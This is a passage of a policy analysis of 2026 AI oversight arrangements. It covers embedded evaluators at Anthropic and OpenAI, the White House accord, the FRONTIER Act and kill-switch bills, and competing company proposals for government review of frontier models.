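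Anthropic's terms for METR are better on access and publication. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe these terms. But they don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

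Apollo's rule on publishing what it hears in conversations could keep serious problems out of its reports. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, according to terms the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Readers would then know that the report left something out, but they might not know what it was.

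Delaying a report is reasonable when early publication would help an attacker. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time for repairs among the principles OpenAI published in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods. A delay becomes harmful if it lasts until the company has replaced the model.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scopes and to assessors' lack of access to Slack, where they could see what staff tell one another. It also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The reply is fair for a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman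 had promised more two months earlier.

### When the company chooses its assessor

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI decide who examines them, what the examiners look at and whether they return.

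OpenAI's control over its assessors matters even if every assessor is honest. OpenAI can approve individual members of the research teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and its agreement with METR is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. A narrow assessment can be accurate and still not address the most worrying question. An assessor that wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism, as a government institute does when it depends on a developer for early access.

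Time is another limit. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers.

METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it should be able to survive without fees from the companies it assesses. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model. Its inclusion in the FTC investigation may also lead developers to share less with it if they expect its notes to reach a regulator.

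The right to complain in public is the best protection in these agreements. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much from a report, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text, which makes it embarrassing for Anthropic to hide an unwelcome finding. A company's decision not to renew an agreement would attract less attention, especially if the company had already hired a different assessor.

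### A flexible standard or a description of current practice

Cato welcomes the accord because companies can change their controls as models change, and can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It also expects audits to find faults before anyone gets hurt. It has reservations because the accord sets no limits on how officials may punish a company that falls short, so they could turn to export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June. Small and future developers also had no say in the text.

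AI Central says the accord lists things every signatory already did, and that in September the companies had called for stronger oversight than they later agreed to. If Congress codifies the four layers, the largest developers will have written the rules themselves and will already meet them, while smaller competitors will have to pay to comply.

The record supports much of this criticism. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information on how they used and monitored AI. The companies also decided which of that information METR could disclose. Sanger likewise found that many of the executives at the signing were already taking the steps in the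 accord.

But outside testing of a model differs from an audit of the company's controls, and AI Central contains little evidence that all six companies had such audits. METR's terms at Anthropic also go beyond earlier practice, because Anthropic no longer has general control over what METR discloses. The accord may have had little to do with that improvement, since Amodei had promised embedded evaluators 17 days before he signed it.

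Cato's two main arguments for the accord also conflict. It praises the text's flexibility and hopes the FTC will enforce it, but the vague wording that gives companies flexibility also makes a broken promise hard to prove. If each company had to publish a short list of facts, such as the auditor's name, the date of the last audit and the number of unresolved findings, the accord would be easier to enforce and companies could still choose how their controls work.

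Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have brought in assessors without the accord, so they are weak evidence of its effect. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are a better test, but the accord sets no deadline for them to name an auditor.

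## July to December 2026: proposals to put government review into law

The White House accord of September 2026 suggested that its controls might one day belong in law. House members had already introduced two bills on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Both would let officials stop a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan in June, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added a tougher outline on November 30. By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

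### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the most detailed bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its duties grow with a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it launches, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
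- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it did.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

The auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would partly fix a weakness of California's law, under which a developer can comply by following an undemanding framework. The verifier also has a reason to be strict, because it must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem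 and the developer failed to make the recommended fix.

Section 8 of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. Developers would not need an official's approval before releasing a model.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. The developer can seek an expedited hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.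 Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to repeat the June action against Anthropic by citing the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models, which was part of Commerce's justification in its June letter. The clause probably wouldn't prevent informal requests either, because they don't legally restrict anything.

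LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23. Its prospects were poor that autumn. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

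### Kill switches and a blocked Senate bill

The other House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. It would amend homeland security law to require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Developers would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

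This bill is about control in an emergency, and a developer could comply with it without giving a government tester early access. It also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make Commerce's orders the only way to handle imminent catastrophic risks. To pass both, Congress would have to decide which secretary was in charge.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a kill switch for AI that only the company could activate. On September 16 he sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay.

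On September 29 a Republican objection also stopped Senator Mark Warner's bill for mandatory safety reviews. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, vowed to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Bipartisan talks on a separate bill had stalled by then, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the election. Objections stopped both blocked bills before a vote, so their failure is little evidence of how the full Senate would vote.

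### OpenAI's evaluator and Anthropic's veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

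In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology objects that this system would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also argues that publicity and later lawsuits are a workable check on most risks but cannot undo a catastrophe.

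Anthropic took the opposite view eight days later. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

The November outline, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further and proposes five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) attacks the principles but summarises them in detail. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers licensed by them, would examine models, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company. An agency such as CAISI would set safety requirements for each level of capability, and could stop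 the training or release of a model that didn't meet them.

Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successors. The agency could extend this period (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement.

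| | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in three tiers | Developers of the most capable models | Developers at or near the frontier |
| Who tests | The developer, an auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | CAISI and certified outside assessors | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
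| Can officials block a release? | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No | Yes, for unacceptable risk or unmet safety requirements |
| For how long | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not applicable | Until the model meets the requirements, in the second case |
| What becomes public | Frameworks, model reports and redacted audits | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Serious incidents; regulators or evaluators see sensitive material |
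| How a developer appeals | Expedited hearing, then federal court | No CAISI decision to appeal | Through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides those on the same subjects | Overrides those on the same risks | States can go further in most areas |
| Status in early December | Not passed | Company proposal | Company proposal |

### What refusing would cost

OpenAI's plan would legally require a developer to take the test but let it reject the advice that followed. If the hypothetical developer, which would lose $100 million by waiting 30 days, expected a bad CAISI report to cost it $30 million in sales and legal risk, it would publish the report and launch. Anthropic's plans would legally require it to take the test and obey any order to wait.

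The FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to give CAISI early access, and officials could still only request a delay unless the secretary issued an order. But the bill would change how much an order could cost the developer. With $1 billion at stake, the developer would agree to wait if it put the chance of an order above 10%. A 45-day provisional order would cost $150 million at the same daily cost, so the developer would agree only if it put the chance above about 67%.

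If the developer expected a 90-day final order to follow, its loss would reach $450 million and the break-even chance would fall to about 22%. Either way, a time limit on formal orders would make an informal request easier to refuse. The effect would be smaller for a developer that also feared losing contracts, a threat that Section 8 doesn't remove.

A developer would rarely save money by defying an actual order, because waiting costs it about $3.3 million a day, while the maximum penalty is $10 million a day.

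### A cyber risk ten days before launch

CAISI might test a model under a voluntary agreement and find, ten days before launch, that the model can break into defended company networks without human help.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would first have to judge whether a single attack could plausibly cause the deaths, injuries or damage in the definition. If not, Section 8 would not apply and officials could only ask for a delay. If so, the secretary would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow it. With ten days left, skipping that step would be hard to justify.

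If the fix failed and the secretary issued a provisional order on day eight, the order could hold back the model until day 53. The developer could seek a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive the order. The official summary mentions no duty to publish the order, so the public might know only that the launch was missed. The summary also does not say how many days the developer has to fix the problem or how quickly the hearing must take place, so the order could expire before the hearing ends.

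The bill could also discourage voluntary testing, since a developer that feared an order might stop showing CAISI its unreleased models. Smaller frontier developers would have no verifier, but the very largest would gain little by withholding models, because their verifier would still have access and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

OpenAI's blueprint leaves the launch decision with the developer. If CAISI recommended a 30-day delay, the company could still lawfully launch on day ten. It would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response, and anyone the model harmed could try to sue. The blueprint doesn't specify how long CAISI's deadline would be or whether the company must publish the findings before launch. Early customers would not know about the risk if the findings came out after launch, but publishing them earlier could help attackers.

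Denying CAISI a veto would not by itself remove Commerce's export powers, so an administration worried about the launch could still send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

### Objections to a federal law

Critics of Amodei's plan say the biggest developers would end up writing the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would use the rules to shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hot Air objects that many safety auditors have ties to Anthropic, so compulsory audits would give its associates influence over its rivals. Hot Air gives no example of an auditor favouring Anthropic. Khan's concern is better founded. Khan argues that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime," and developers would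 help CAISI design its measurements.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that it leaves small companies alone. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The bill also bars verifiers that aren't independent of the industry and requires Congress's auditors to report each year on verifiers' independence, but developers would still hire their own verifiers. Khan thinks government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and with more independence, because there are only about five frontier developers.

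That would require more expertise than CAISI has. Khan estimates that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan implied a budget of about $100 million a year, ten times the present one. He expects the main difficulties to be hiring experts whom companies pay far more and building classified computing systems. Agreeing on definitions also takes time. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

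Because of these delays, it matters how a federal bill treats state laws. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, neither will protect the public. The FRONTIER Act's framework duty would begin a year after enactment at the earliest, so a gap would open if the ban on state rules took effect immediately. The June draft's override would have ended after three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues for federal leadership because no state can fully match Washington's expertise and access. Amodei, by contrast, says any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

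Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes this a practical worry. The FRONTIER Act addresses it better, because its orders expire and the secretary has to defend them. Even so, a secretary could keep renewing a 90-day order, and every later administration would inherit the power.

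Speed matters to critics because the rules would not bind Chinese developers. Hot Air notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would equal a quarter to a half of that lead, though the developer could still sell the model and would probably be allowed to use it for safety research. Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips that China can buy.

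The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold could become as outdated as the thresholds in state law, because officials could raise it but not lower it. Amodei's capability levels would stay relevant longer but give the agency more discretion. Hot Air published a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 1% of what the leading models now use, and could therefore cover smaller developers.

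Others think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts anyone can write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game. As evidence, Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy California's law that is separate from its main safety policy.

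### Voluntary review with public rules

Congress or the White House could also keep participation optional and make the process more open. Tillipman's plan for a published method with a secret annex would fit this approach. Khan would add outside checks on the method and give the public agency the final say over its wording.

Accrediting independent assessors would give developers a choice of who tests their systems. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would certify assessors and help fund them, and the same system could work without compulsory tests. Developers might choose the most lenient assessor, so CAISI would need to withdraw accreditation from those that missed serious problems, much as the FRONTIER Act would revoke verifiers' licences.

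A log of government requests would take even fewer resources. Officials would record who asked a developer to delay or limit a model, when, why and under what authority, along with the company's answer. They could publish the entry after the launch, without the sensitive details. In June, such a log could have shown whether officials approved OpenAI's first customers or only saw their names. It would also give a court evidence of pressure, although an official could evade it with an unrecorded phone call. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan took a smaller step by ordering a study of informal government pressure on AI companies, known as "jawboning".

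Openness would make it harder for officials to punish a refusal quietly, but it would not stop a developer from declining every test and releasing a dangerous model.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted such principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. An international agreement could make developers less likely to favour one country's testers over another's, but UK AISI will depend on developers' consent until Parliament passes a bill.
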